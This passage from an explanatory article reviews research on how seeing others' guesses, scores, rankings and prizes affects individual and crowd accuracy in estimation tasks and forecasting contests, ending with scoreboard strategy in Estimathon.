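| Who refuses to move | Guesses | Mean | Miss of the mean | Average person's miss |
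|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone revises | 100, 200, 600 | 300 | 50 | 217 |
| Nobody | 250, 275, 375 | 300 | 50 | 67 |
| The person who guessed 600 | 250, 275, 600 | 375 | 25 | 142 |
| The person who guessed 100 | 100, 275, 375 | 250 | 100 | 117 |
| The person who guessed 200 | 250, 200, 375 | 275 | 75 | 92 |

Individual guesses get closer to the truth on average in every case, but the mean improves only when the person who guessed 600 refuses to change their guess. The person who guessed 200 was the most accurate of the three, but their refusal makes the mean worse because it pulls the mean down, and the truth is above it.

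Equal influence can still shift the median. When all three people revise their guesses, the median rises from 200 to 275, closer to the mean. This can be an improvement for lopsided guesses of large quantities, where the median is often too low.

People can also revise more than once. DeGroot proved in 1974 that, under general conditions, a group that keeps applying the rule ends up agreeing on a weighted mean of its first guesses, as Becker (2018) explains in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*. With equal influence, all three people would end up at 300, and each would be exactly as accurate as the mean of their first guesses.

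### How much weight people give their own guess

If two people are equally likely to be right, each should usually move halfway towards the other. Most people move less. *Own and others’ confidence in social information use* (Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman, 2026) reports two experiments with 203 and 213 Americans. In one, people estimated how many animals were in a picture, and in the other they predicted how US states would vote in the 2020 presidential election. Everyone then saw another participant's answer and confidence, and could revise their own answer. On average, people gave their own answer a weight of 0.63 for the animals and 0.70 for the election.

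These averages combine different reactions. In the animal task, people compromised 72 per cent of the time, kept their own answer 19 per cent of the time and copied the other person 9 per cent of the time. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier experiment in which 59 people answered 15 general-knowledge questions. They kept their own answer more often, 53 per cent of the time, while compromising 43 per cent of the time and copying 4 per cent of the time.

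People changed their guesses most when they were unsure and the other person was sure. In that situation, Gradassi and colleagues found that the weight people gave their own answer fell to 0.50 for the animals and 0.63 for the election. Following confident people helps only if they are more accurate, and Moussaïd and colleagues found almost no correlation between confidence and accuracy. Only the highest of their six confidence ratings was a useful sign of accuracy. Answers with that rating were good or very good 80 per cent of the time, but 39 per cent of answers with the next rating down were bad or very bad.

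People's responses also depend on how far apart the guesses are. Moussaïd and colleagues found that when the other person's guess was close to their own, people tended to keep theirs and become more confident in it. They were most willing to change their guess when the two were moderately far apart, and less willing when the other guess was so far away that it looked like a mistake.

Despite this variation, the simple rule predicts revisions fairly well. Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, tested it on 861 people who estimated proportions of colours or numbers of objects. Using the same typical weights for everyone reduced the prediction error by 31 per cent for colours and 18 per cent for objects, compared with assuming nobody would change their answer. A control experiment suggested that more than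 two thirds of the remaining error came from people's own inconsistency, which no rule could predict.

Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026), in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, suggest that people move towards guesses that lie close to other guesses, rather than towards the average. If half a group guesses 0 and the other half guesses 100, for example, the average is 50, which nobody guessed. They tested both explanations on almost 20,000 revisions from experiments in which people estimated the correlation in a scatter plot after seeing up to three other guesses. On their main measure, moving towards clusters fitted the data better than averaging in all five versions of the experiment, even when they excluded people who hadn't changed their guess. Another measure gave less clear results.

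If people move their guesses towards the largest cluster, the mean can change even when nobody has special influence. Suppose four people guess 100, 110, 120 and 600. Their mean is 232.5, but if the fourth person moves close to the others, the mean will fall to about 110. The new mean will be more accurate if the fourth person had added a digit by mistake, but less accurate if they were the only one who knew the answer.

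### The Zurich experiment

The best-known evidence that seeing others' guesses is harmful comes from *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011). The researchers recruited 144 students at ETH Zurich and divided them into 12 groups of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006, five times in a row each. They earned 1.40 Swiss francs for every answer within 10 per cent of the truth, and smaller sums for answers within 20 or 40 per cent, so they had no financial reason to agree with one another.

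Between answers, the students saw one of three things:

- only their own previous answer
- the ordinary mean of all 12 answers
- everyone's answers, as a list and as a chart of how they had changed

Each group answered two questions under each condition. Lorenz and colleagues measured the crowd's accuracy by the geometric mean, because the ordinary mean was far too high. The true number of murders was 198, for example, while the geometric mean of all the students' first guesses was 174 and the ordinary mean was 838.

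Students' guesses moved much closer together when they saw other people's answers, but the error of the geometric mean did not fall significantly. Hardly anything changed when they saw only their own answers.

The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's guesses. Lorenz and colleagues counted how many of the 12 guesses lay on each side of the truth and took the smaller number as a score. The score is 6 if the truth is in the middle and 0 if the guesses are all too high or all too low. Seeing other people's answers lowered the score by about one point. This matters to an outsider who consults the group, because a narrow spread of guesses looks reassuring but the truth may lie outside it.

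Students who saw others' answers also became more confident, which Lorenz and colleagues regard as a psychological trap. Some of the extra confidence was probably justified. The diversity prediction theorem implies that individuals' average squared error must fall if the guesses become less spread out while the crowd's error stays the same. Becker reports that a reanalysis by Farrell confirmed this for the Zurich data. The students therefore had good reason to trust their own answers more than before, but not to place more trust in the group's average.

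"Undermine" is therefore a strong word for what happened to the crowd's estimate, since its error even fell slightly, especially when students saw the mean. Lorenz and colleagues think the improvement was luck. The geometric mean was too low for all six questions, and the ordinary mean that students saw was usually much too high, so it pulled their guesses up towards the truth.

Showing the ordinary mean also gave individual students a lot of influence over the number the others saw. A few entered absurdly large numbers for fun to see how far they could move the mean, and another seems to have confused metres with kilometres. The researchers removed these answers from the analysis, but the other students had already seen their effect on the mean.

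Other evidence supports the pessimistic reading. In the experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues, the crowd's estimate was more often far off after people had seen one other person's guess, whether the researchers used the mean, the median or the geometric mean. Anyone who collects guesses can guard against this by keeping the ones people made before they saw anyone else's, so that the original crowd estimate is still available.

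### Groups with and without a central member

Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reached a more optimistic conclusion in an experiment first published in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online, showed them pictures, and asked them to estimate quantities, such as the calories in a meal or the coins in a bowl, and percentages, such as the share of a crowd wearing hats. Everyone answered each question three times.

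The researchers arranged most of the participants in networks of 40. In the decentralised networks everyone had the same number of contacts, while in the centralised ones a randomly chosen person had many more than anyone else. Before revising their guesses, people saw the average guess of their contacts, but they didn't know what kind of network they were in. A control group didn't see any information about other people's guesses.

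| Change from first to third guess | Decentralised | Centralised | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the guesses | 43% smaller | 42% smaller | 3% smaller |
| Average person's error | 23% smaller | – | 3% smaller |
| Error of the median | 12% smaller | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Error of the mean | 10% smaller | No reliable change | No reliable change |

The spread of guesses fell sharply in the decentralised networks, as it had in Zurich, but this time the crowd's estimate improved. Individuals' estimates still improved about twice as much as the crowd's. Becker argues, based on simulations with the Zurich data, that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement in the crowd's estimate.

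Becker and his colleagues expected the median to improve by moving towards the mean, as in the example with three people. The mean also improved, which they had not expected, since everyone had the same number of contacts. It improved because people with more accurate first guesses changed them less, which gave those guesses more influence.

Inaccurate people revise more partly because they are often further from the average and so have further to move. But when the researchers compared people who were equally far from their contacts' average, the accurate ones still moved less. The correlation between a person's error and the size of their revision fell from 0.41 to 0.25 after adjusting for this distance. Madirolas and de Polavieja had found the same tendency in the Zurich data and used it to decide whose guesses deserved more weight.

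The decentralised groups that showed this tendency most strongly also improved the most. But the tendency doesn't guarantee an improvement. In the example with three people, the most accurate person stood firm and the mean got worse. The tendency helps when the accurate people who stand firm are, on balance, on the same side of the mean as the truth.

In the centralised networks, the result depended on the central member's guess. If the true number is 100 and the group's mean is 90, a central member who guesses 105 or even 120 pulls the group towards the truth, while one who guesses 70 pulls it away. When the central member's guess was on the same side of the mean as the truth, the error of the mean fell by 43 per cent. When it was on the other side, the error rose by 19 per cent. The researchers could sort the groups this way only because they knew the answers, so a real group with an influential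 member wouldn't know which result to expect.

### When unequal influence helps

Becker's results seem to favour giving everyone an equal voice. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, found that this depends on how the first guesses are distributed. In their model, a randomly chosen person gets extra influence:

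group's estimate = ω × that person's guess + (1 − ω) × mean of all the guesses

When ω is 0, everyone's guess counts equally, and when ω is 1, only the chosen person's guess counts. Favouring one person can help even if that person is chosen at random, because a few people who guess far too high drag the mean up, and the chosen person is probably not one of them.

The five invented guesses of 2,000, 5,000, 9,000, 20,000 and 100,000 illustrate this. Their mean is 27,200. Suppose the true number is 10,000 and ω is one third.

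| Guess of the person with extra influence | Group's estimate | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has extra influence | 27,200 | 17,200 |
| 2,000 | 18,800 | 8,800 |
| 5,000 | 19,800 | 9,800 |
| 9,000 | 21,100 | 11,100 |
| 20,000 | 24,800 | 14,800 |
| 100,000 | 51,500 | 41,500 |

The group does better in four of the five cases. If the true number were 30,000, it would do worse in all five, because the plain mean would already be close.

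Almaatouq and colleagues tested the idea on four published experiments, with 2,885 people in 99 groups and 54 estimation tasks. They calculated whether the first guesses for each task fitted a normal or a lognormal distribution better. The more lognormal the guesses were, the more likely a group's mean was to improve after people interacted. Centralised influence gave smaller errors than decentralised influence when the lognormal distribution fitted better, and larger errors when the normal one did. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had reached a similar conclusion from a mathematical model, that whether influence helps or harms a group depends on how accurate and diverse the group is to begin with.

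This partly reconciles the conflicting results, but it is a weak argument for appointing a leader. The model measures how often the group gets closer to the truth, not how much closer it gets. In the table, the five misses with unequal influence average 17,200, the same as the miss of the plain mean, because the rare bad case cancels out all the good ones. Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of scoring errors can change the result. A group that can collect everyone's guesses can also protect itself against wild ones more safely by taking the median.

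In their reanalysis, Almaatouq and colleagues also assume that any interaction makes influence less equal, because some people talk more, persuade better or refuse to change their guesses. That is plausible, but in most groups they did not measure each person's influence directly.

They suggest that the same reasoning explains why open discussion only sometimes beats an exchange of numbers. Talkative people can dominate a discussion, while procedures such as Delphi keep influence more equal. The evidence comparing the two is mixed. Becker cites a 1973 experiment by Gustafson and colleagues in which discussion improved estimates and written feedback did not, but suspects the experiment was too small to detect a benefit from the feedback. The language models that counted disks in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* also gained less from exchanging numbers (an effect size of 0.24)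 than from discussion.

### Choosing which guesses to show

An organiser can also influence a crowd by choosing which guesses people see. In *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups* (2017), Jayles, Kim and colleagues secretly added accurate information to what participants saw, and the group's estimate improved. Their model also predicted that a moderate amount of false information could help if it overstated the true value, because this would offset people's tendency to underestimate large quantities. However, an organiser who already knows the answer doesn't need a crowd, and showing people invented guesses deceives them.

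In *Crowd control*, Jayles and colleagues found a way to do something similar with real guesses. They put 216 students in groups of 12 and asked each of them 36 questions about large quantities. After answering alone, each student saw between one and 11 of the other guesses in their group and answered again. The researchers chose those guesses in three ways:

- at random
- the ones closest to the group's median
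- the ones closest to a number above the median, which was meant to correct for underestimation

To find the higher number, they took the logarithm of the median guess, divided it by 0.9 and converted it back. A median of 1,000 becomes about 2,150, and a median of 10,000 becomes about 27,800. They got the 0.9 from 98 questions in an earlier study, and the new questions gave almost the same figure. For the five invented guesses, the method turns the median of 9,000 into about 24,800, so someone who sees only one guess would usually see 20,000 instead of 9,000.

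Individuals became more accurate no matter how the researchers chose which guesses to show them, because everyone's answers moved closer together. They improved more when they saw guesses near the median or near the higher number than when they saw random ones. The crowd's estimate improved most when people saw the higher guesses. Seeing several guesses instead of one also reduced underestimation, partly because people gave more weight to guesses above their own than to those below, so sharing guesses tended to raise the group's answers.

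The method works only for questions that people tend to underestimate. On a question where most people guess too high, it would make the crowd's estimate worse. If the organiser only wants a better crowd estimate, they could apply the same correction to the median without showing anyone anything. But showing people the higher guesses also improves their individual answers.

Another choice is whether to show people a list of guesses or a single average. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) compared three displays: guesses in ascending order, guesses in random order, and only their geometric mean. Everyone who saw the mean knew how many guesses it combined. People moved further towards the others when they saw the mean, especially if it combined many guesses. But accuracy improved by similar amounts with all three displays.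 People's reactions stopped changing much once the display was based on three to five guesses.

People in this experiment gave more weight to others' guesses the further those guesses were from their own. Moussaïd and colleagues had found the opposite for very distant guesses. The results may differ because the two experiments measured distance differently, and perhaps also because people find it easier to dismiss one stranger's odd guess than a number based on several people's guesses.

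If an organiser shows an average, the geometric mean seems a better choice than the ordinary mean for large quantities. In Zurich, the ordinary mean of the first guesses about registered assaults was more than 14 times the true number. By chance, showing this mean moved guesses in the right direction, but an organiser could not rely on that.

### When everyone sees the same wrong number

A guess can also change as it passes between people. Someone may mishear it or write a wrong digit on the board. An experiment in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* compared these two kinds of mistake. The 600 participants worked in groups of four and estimated the temperature of a room over 25 rounds. The thermometer they saw was always right, but the researchers had told them it might be wrong. The temperature could be anywhere from 50 to 250, with no unit, so the reading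 often looked implausible.

From the second round on, participants also saw the others' previous estimates. Some groups saw these estimates unchanged. In others, the researchers changed each estimate by up to 5 in either direction, separately for each person who saw it. In the remaining groups, they changed each estimate once before displaying it, so several people could see the same altered number.

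Groups that saw shared errors spent more rounds clustered tightly around a wrong temperature than groups whose members saw separate errors (p = 0.016). The difference was that the same error reached several people at once, not that they followed one another more closely. In a group of four, each person's estimate goes to three others. Three separate errors partly cancel out, so one error shared by all three people adds three times as much variance to the average of what the group sees.

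Separate errors sometimes even helped groups leave a wrong answer they had settled on, compared with groups that saw the correct numbers. This only weakly supports adding errors on purpose, because it happened only in some circumstances and the thermometer gave people the right answer in every round. For a team that writes everyone's guesses on one sheet, having each person check their own number before anyone revises is a more useful precaution.

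## Do scores, rankings and prizes make guesses better?

Scores can improve a group's guesses, mainly by showing members which people's guesses deserve attention. Hardly anyone has tested whether people estimate better when they know their rank. A prize for the closest guess gives people a reason to submit something other than their best guess. This makes individual guesses worse, but in theory it can make the crowd's average better.

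### Four kinds of feedback

A player guesses that a jar holds 700 beads when it holds 1,000. An organiser could then tell the player any of four things.

| Feedback | Example | What it can teach | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | "It was 1,000" | The size and direction of the error, so a player who keeps guessing too low can aim higher | The next question may be of a different kind, with errors in the other direction |
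| The player's own score | "You missed by 30 per cent" | Whether the player's method works | It gives no direction, so the player may guess even lower next time |
| Other people's scores | "Ana missed by 5 per cent" | Whom to follow on similar questions | Ana may have been lucky |
| The player's rank | "You came fourth out of six" | Whether other people could do better | A player can come first with a bad guess if everyone else's is worse |

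Rank contains the least information about the quantity being guessed, but it may still affect how hard people try. In his 1954 theory of social comparison, the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people judge their abilities against other people's when they have no objective standard. Someone whose guess is off by 30 per cent may not know whether that is good until they hear how others did.

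Most research on rank feedback is about effort. *Invoking Social Comparison to Improve Performance by Ranking Employees* tests whether ranking makes people more productive, and whether the effect changes when the ranking is public or affects their pay. *First-Place Loving and Last-Place Loathing* (2015) found that people love being first and hate being last, but it also used a task that rewards hard work. Extra effort improves an estimate only if some of the error came from carelessness.

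### Do people guess better when they know their score?

In *Summary accuracy feedback and the left digit effect in number line estimation*, Kayton, Williams and colleagues (2022) tested whether scores reduce a common bias. They asked students to mark where numbers belong on a line from 0 to 1,000. People usually place 299 much too far to the left of 302, apparently because they focus too much on the first digit.

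The students placed the same 120 numbers three times. In the second round, some received a score out of 100 after every 20 numbers. An average miss of 5 per cent of the line's length scored 50, and an average miss of 10 per cent or more scored zero. The researchers also reminded these students to look at every digit. The first experiment had 153 participants, and the second, which made the scores competitive, had 145.

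Overall accuracy improved in both experiments, but the first-digit bias didn't shrink in either. The scores came with reminders, so it is unclear how much the scores themselves contributed. If scores mostly reduce careless errors, they will help individuals more than crowds, because averaging already removes much of the effect of those errors.

It is hard to find an experiment that changes only whether guessers see their rank, even in tasks where people give ranges or say how confident they are. *A Little Competition Never Hurt Anyone's Relevance Assessments*, by Jin, Carman and Xie, seems to come closest. It tested a leaderboard on online workers who judged whether documents were relevant to a topic. The leaderboard improved their work if the best performers also received a bonus. But careful reading can settle whether a document is relevant, while someone estimating how many lifts the Empire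 State Building has can't find the answer by taking more care.

Large forecasting tournaments don't show whether ranking people improves their guesses. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* describes one in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events, either by trading in a prediction market or by stating probabilities. The organisers ranked the traders by earnings and the others by accuracy, so there was no unranked group for comparison.

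### Seeing the best guess so far

An organiser who knows the answer can give people a much stronger hint by pointing out the best guess so far. King, Cheng and colleagues (2012), in *Is the true 'wisdom of the crowd' to copy successful individuals?*, tested this with 429 people who guessed the number of sweets in a jar that held 752. Some saw no other guesses. Others saw the previous guess, a random earlier guess, the mean of the earlier guesses, or the best guess so far. Yong (2011), in *Knowledgeable individuals protect the wisdom of crowds*, gives the median guesses.

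| What people saw | Median guess | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 751 | 0.1% low |
| The previous guess, a random guess or the mean | 882 to 1,109 | 17% to 47% high |
| The best guess so far | 795 | 6% high |

People who saw the best guess made fewer wild guesses, and groups of 10 were about as accurate as groups of 70. King and colleagues see this as one reason people like to follow experts, because copying successful people can make both individuals and small groups accurate.

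The experiment doesn't quite show that. Telling people that 740 is the best guess so far also tells them that the answer is closer to 740 than to any other earlier guess. After a few dozen guesses, this nearly reveals the answer. Yong points out that real crowds rarely have someone who can give them this information. Even with this help, the median was further from the truth than the median of people who saw nothing. The latter missed by only one sweet, though, which must have been partly luck.

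The contrast with the other conditions may also be less reliable than one would expect with 429 participants. When people see earlier guesses, one very high guess can raise many later ones, so the guesses in a sequence are not independent.

### Choosing whom to follow

People usually have to judge one another by how they did on earlier questions. *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds* (Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues, 2020) describes an online game based on this. Players in groups of 12 estimated the correlation in each of 20 scatter plots, one per round. Denton and colleagues later used these experiments to study how people revise their guesses.

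In each round, all the plots had the same true correlation, but some players got clear plots while others got plots with few points, outliers or a curved pattern. Players didn't know how good their plots were. Each player's plots stayed equally clear for ten rounds, and then the researchers reshuffled who got which kind.

Players first guessed alone. Most then saw the guesses of up to three others and revised their own. In the first experiment, with 719 people, everyone received feedback. Some groups could choose whom to follow in the next round, while others had fixed contacts. In the second, with 702 people, all the connected groups could choose whom to follow, and players saw either no scores, only their own, or everybody's.

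The table shows how much smaller the errors of the revised guesses were. The last two columns cover rounds 6–10 and 16–20, after players had some time to find out who was doing well.

| Comparison | Individuals, all rounds | Group's mean, all rounds | Individuals, later rounds | Group's mean, later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score instead of no scores | 7% | 11% | 21% | 29% |
| Everyone's scores instead of only one's own | 20% | 16% | 32% | 29% |
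| Chosen contacts instead of fixed ones | 17% | 18% | 36% | 40% |

The first two figures, for players who saw their own score, could be due to chance. All the others are statistically clear.

Feedback did not make players noticeably better at reading scatter plots. Their guesses before seeing anyone else's were about equally accurate in every condition, including when they worked alone with or without feedback. According to Denton and colleagues, the feedback in the first experiment included both the true correlation and the player's accuracy, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

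Players did learn whom to follow. The correlation between a player's performance and number of followers was 0.62 when players could see everyone's scores, 0.3 when they saw only their own, and 0.2 when they saw none. As the rounds went on, a few successful players gained most of the followers. After the reshuffle, players spread their follows more widely again before settling on new favourites.

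Players also learned when to trust their own guesses. As in Becker's networks, those with accurate first guesses tended to change them less, and here this tendency grew over the rounds when players saw scores. This may be why seeing their own scores helped players, even though it gave them no direct information about anyone else.

When group members chose their contacts, the group's mean guess had 16 per cent less error than the best of 12 players who worked alone with feedback, so following successful players did not just mean copying the best one. When Almaatouq and colleagues averaged only the players with the best past scores, the results improved as they dropped weak players, until about four were left. Dropping more eventually made the average worse. This agrees with the earlier evidence for small groups of good guessers.

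But the game suited this kind of learning. The players with clear plots kept them for ten rounds, so a good score reliably predicted good guesses in later rounds. When the researchers added random error to the scores in simulations, connected groups gradually lost their advantage, until they did no better than people who never saw one another's guesses.

### Does the best score belong to the best guesser?

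Scores contain a lot of luck even when the organiser reports them correctly. If two unbiased players have normally distributed errors, typically 10 for one and 15 for the other, the better player will be closer to the truth on only 63 per cent of questions. After 13 questions, the better player will have the smaller total squared error about 92 per cent of the time, but that assumes the questions are all of the same kind and there are only two players. With more players, a weaker one is more likely to come first.

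*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) describes a more extreme case. Contestants give probabilities for about 100 future events, and the scoring favours the more accurate of any two contestants. Yet in simulations with many contestants, some of them very accurate, the overall winner was not likely to be one of the most accurate. Aldous contrasts this with sports leagues, where the winner is likely to be one of the strongest teams.

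For example, say that each of 100 events has a 50 per cent chance of occurring, and one contestant knows this. Twenty others are typically off by 10 percentage points, in random directions. If the contestant with the smallest total squared error wins, each of the 20 has about a 16 per cent chance of beating the one who knows the probabilities, and the chance that at least one does is about 97 per cent. Small errors add little to the expected total squared error, and among 20 people, some will happen to err towards what actually occurs.

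The paradox arises only when chance decides the events. On questions with fixed answers, such as the number of beads in a jar, nobody can beat a person who knows every answer. But if everyone is unsure, the winner of a single contest may have been lucky, so one win gives other guessers little reason to follow them.

### Why a prize for the closest guess discourages honest guesses

When a prize goes to the closest guess, a guess in the middle of a crowd wins only if the truth falls in a very small range around it, because other guesses lie close to it on both sides.

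Say five people have guessed that a jar holds 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 beads. A sixth player can see these guesses and thinks the true number is normally distributed around 505, with a standard deviation of 100. The table compares some guesses the sixth player could enter.

| Entry | Wins if the true number is | Chance of winning | Expected miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 505 (honest) | between 502.5 and 507.5 | 2% | 80 |
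| 521 | above 520.5 | 44% | 81 |
| 479 | below 479.5 | 40% | 82 |
| 600 | above 560 | 29% | 113 |

A player who guesses just outside the crowd is about one bead less accurate but 22 times as likely to win. Guessing much further out lowers the chance of winning, because more of the likely numbers are then closer to 520, which someone else guessed. If the contest instead paid each person according to their own accuracy, 505 would be the best entry.

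In many contests, people can't see the other entries, but they can still move their guesses away from the number they expect most others to choose. The organisers at Plymouth and Holland Casino both gave prizes for the closest guesses, so some of the best-known data on crowds may include entries that were not quite honest opinions. But a visitor who had no idea what others had guessed would have had little to gain by exaggerating.

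### How exaggeration can help the average

The average of these strategic guesses can be more accurate than the average of honest ones. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer proved this in *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (2013) for a model in which each forecaster has one clue that everybody shares and one private clue. A prize for the closest forecast leads them to exaggerate what their private clues suggest, though they don't care what the average is, unlike the juror who overstates a claim for damages to raise it. Their exaggeration improves the average because it gives less weight to the shared clue, whose error averaging can't remove.

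The effect is easy to calculate for a group estimating the length of a river. Everyone has read the same atlas, and each person also has a private clue. The atlas and the clues are each typically wrong by 100 km, and their errors are all independent. An honest person who wants to minimise their own squared error gives the atlas and their clue equal weight. The table shows how the typical miss changes if everyone gives their private clue more weight.

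| Weight on the private clue | One person (km) | Mean of three people (km) | Mean of a huge crowd (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 71 | 58 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 79 | 50 | 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 58 | 0 |

Exaggerating makes each person's guess less accurate but makes a large crowd's combined guess much more accurate. In a group of three, too much exaggeration cancels the gain because the members' private errors don't average out well enough.

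This result is theoretical, and it assumes that contestants reason correctly about one another and that their private clues are right on average. If everyone's own impression of a full jar is too low, giving those impressions more weight will make the crowd's estimate worse.

### Paying for individual or group accuracy

In *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues (2019) seem at first to have found the opposite. They asked 141 people in 23 groups to mark places on a map of London, such as the area where most Korean people live. After their first answer, people sometimes saw a star marking the group's mean position, and then everyone answered again.

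On some questions, people earned entries in a prize draw if their own final answer was accurate, and on others if the group's mean was accurate. Bazazi and colleagues measured diversity by how far the final answers lay from the mean of the first ones, and group error by how far the mean of the final answers lay from the right place. The table shows the probability, given the data, that seeing the star had each effect. The researchers treat probabilities above 90 or 95 per cent as strong evidence.

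| What earned the reward | Star reduced diversity | Star affected group error |
|---|---|---|
| Own accuracy | 99.9% | 99.6% (larger error) |
| Group's accuracy | 73% (weak evidence of any effect) | 69% (weak evidence of any effect) |

So people playing for themselves moved towards the group's mean, and their group's answer got worse. This doesn't contradict the theory of competitive crowds, because these people were not competing. Each could earn an entry by being accurate, no matter how the others did, so it made sense to use the star as a clue. A prize for only the closest answer would have given them a reason to keep their guesses away from it.

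The abstract's claim that diversity and group wisdom increased under group rewards is stronger than the results support. The star made no clear difference under group rewards, and there was no strong evidence that diversity or error differed overall between the two kinds of reward. The star had a clear effect only under the other kind of reward, which is only weak evidence that the type of reward made the difference.

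Conformity alone also can't explain the larger group error, because the mean doesn't change if everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards it. Some people must have moved a larger fraction than others, which pulled the mean away from the right place. Perhaps the people who had been closest to the right place gave up their answers too easily, but the published results don't show whether this happened.

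### Paying people who are right when others are wrong

Rewards can also change which information people look for. Mann and Helbing (2016), in *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*, studied this with a model of yes-or-no votes. In the model, many factors determine the answer, some more important than others. Each person can watch only one factor and votes based on it, and people gradually copy whoever earns the most.

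An example with four factors shows the problem. Each factor points to "yes" or "no" at random, and the right answer is the weighted majority, with one factor counting twice as much as each of the others. A person who watches the big factor is right 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5 per cent for a person who watches a small one. If every correct vote earns the same reward, each person does best by watching the big factor, so the crowd is also right 87.5 per cent of the time. The majority would always be right if two fifths of the people watched the big factor and one fifth watched each small one.

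Mann and Helbing compared three rewards:

- a fixed payment for every correct vote
- a fixed sum that everyone with a correct vote shares, as in a betting market
- a payment for a correct vote only when fewer than half of the people are right

With 10,000 factors, fixed payments led almost everyone to watch the most important one. Sharing a fixed sum spread people over the top tenth of the factors, and the majority was right about 65 per cent of the time. Spreading people evenly over all the factors raised that to about 80 per cent. Paying people for being right in a minority raised it to nearly 100 per cent, because people who watched neglected factors earned money whenever the majority was wrong.

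Under the last rule, nobody gets paid if the crowd becomes perfect, because there is never a correct minority. In the example with four factors, everyone would earn nothing if attention were divided ideally. The model avoids this by rescaling rewards to keep the average payment the same, but an organiser with a real budget would have to pay people for very rare events.

*Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition* (2022) analyses a milder option for people who decide one after another and can see earlier choices. A small amount of competition usually makes the majority more likely to be right, though each person becomes slightly less accurate on average. The reward must still depend on accuracy, because otherwise people would look for an unusual opinion, true or not.

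Both are models of votes between options, and neither has been tested on people who guess numbers. But in both, as in the theory of competitive crowds, the reward that makes each person most accurate may not make the group most accurate.

### Do more questions make contests honest?

Many contests add up scores over a series of questions and give the prize to whoever has the highest total. The forum post *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* points out that finishing among the top few is a different goal from being as accurate as possible, especially when there are few questions. Many people believe that giving honest guesses becomes the best strategy if a contest is long enough.

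Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, proved that this belief is false. Researchers already knew that weak forecasters can gain by exaggerating. Extreme probabilities lower their expected score but make it more variable, which gives them a better chance of overtaking someone. They showed that a very strong forecaster can instead gain by moving towards everyone else's forecasts, however many events there are.

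In a simple example, forecasters compete to predict ten events, and the one with the lowest total squared error wins. The strongest forecaster correctly thinks each event has a 90 per cent chance, while the rivals know nothing and always answer 50 per cent.

| Strongest forecaster's answer | Expected total error | Wins outright if at most | Chance of winning outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (honest) | 0.9 | 2 events fail to happen | 93% |
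| 70% | 1.3 | 3 events fail to happen | 99% |

Answering 70 per cent gives a worse forecast but protects the lead against bad luck. If the rivals kept answering 50 per cent, they could win only if the favourite was very unlucky, so they would do better to exaggerate. An organiser might therefore receive misleading forecasts from both the strongest contestant and the weakest.

Monroe and colleagues also proved that two contestants will report roughly what they believe if each thinks they could win and is unsure enough about the events and about what the other will report. These conditions can fail in a long contest, because the better forecaster pulls ahead and the other no longer has a realistic chance of winning.

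Some proposed contests give people less reason to misreport their forecasts. In one design, a lottery awards a point for each event, and better forecasts have a higher chance of winning it. The person with the most points wins the contest. The lottery makes the result more random, and organisers rarely use such designs. An organiser who can afford it could avoid misreporting by paying everyone for their own accuracy, though a large prize attracts more attention than many small payments.

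### What a live scoreboard could do in Estimathon

None of these experiments used an Estimathon scoreboard, so we can only infer how their results apply to the game. When a team with no good ranges submits a good range with a ratio of 1, its score falls from 81,920 to 45,056, and its rivals learn from the scoreboard that the team knows an answer well. They can't see that answer, so they can't benefit in the way that the players who chose whom to follow did.

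A team's own results are also a poor guide to which member to trust, because the problems have little in common and a range may have contained the right answer only because it was very wide.

The scoreboard probably has more effect on how much risk teams take. Near the end of a contest in which the lowest score wins, for example, the leading team might have 304 points and no slips left. The second team has nine good ranges whose ratios add up to 20, so its score is (10 + 20) × 2⁴, or 480. It has one slip left and one unanswered problem. The chances below are the team's own estimates.

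| Last range | Chance that it is good | Score if good | Score if wrong | Expected score | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 10 | 90% | 320 | 480 | 336 | 0% |
| Ratio of 7 | 60% | 296 | 480 | 370 | 60% |

The wider range would probably score better on average, but a team that could see the leader's 304 points and cared only about winning would submit the narrower one.

A leader with a slip left, by contrast, may do better not to narrow a good range. Suppose its score of 304 comes from ten good ranges whose ratios add up to 28, and one of them has a ratio of 12. Narrowing that range to a ratio of 2 would improve the score to 224 if the new range was good, but worsen it to 416 if not. If no rival can get below 304, the leader should keep the old range, even if it is fairly sure of the narrower one. It can still safely use the slip on an unanswered problem, because a wrong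 answer there scores the same as a blank.

An organiser who wants teams to show what they really believe could hide the scoreboard for the last few minutes, so that teams are less able to adjust their risks to their rivals' scores. The organiser could also reward every team that beats a fixed score, which would give teams less reason to care about rank, though a team just short of the target would still be tempted to gamble. Both changes would probably make the game less exciting to watch.

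## How wide should a team's range be?

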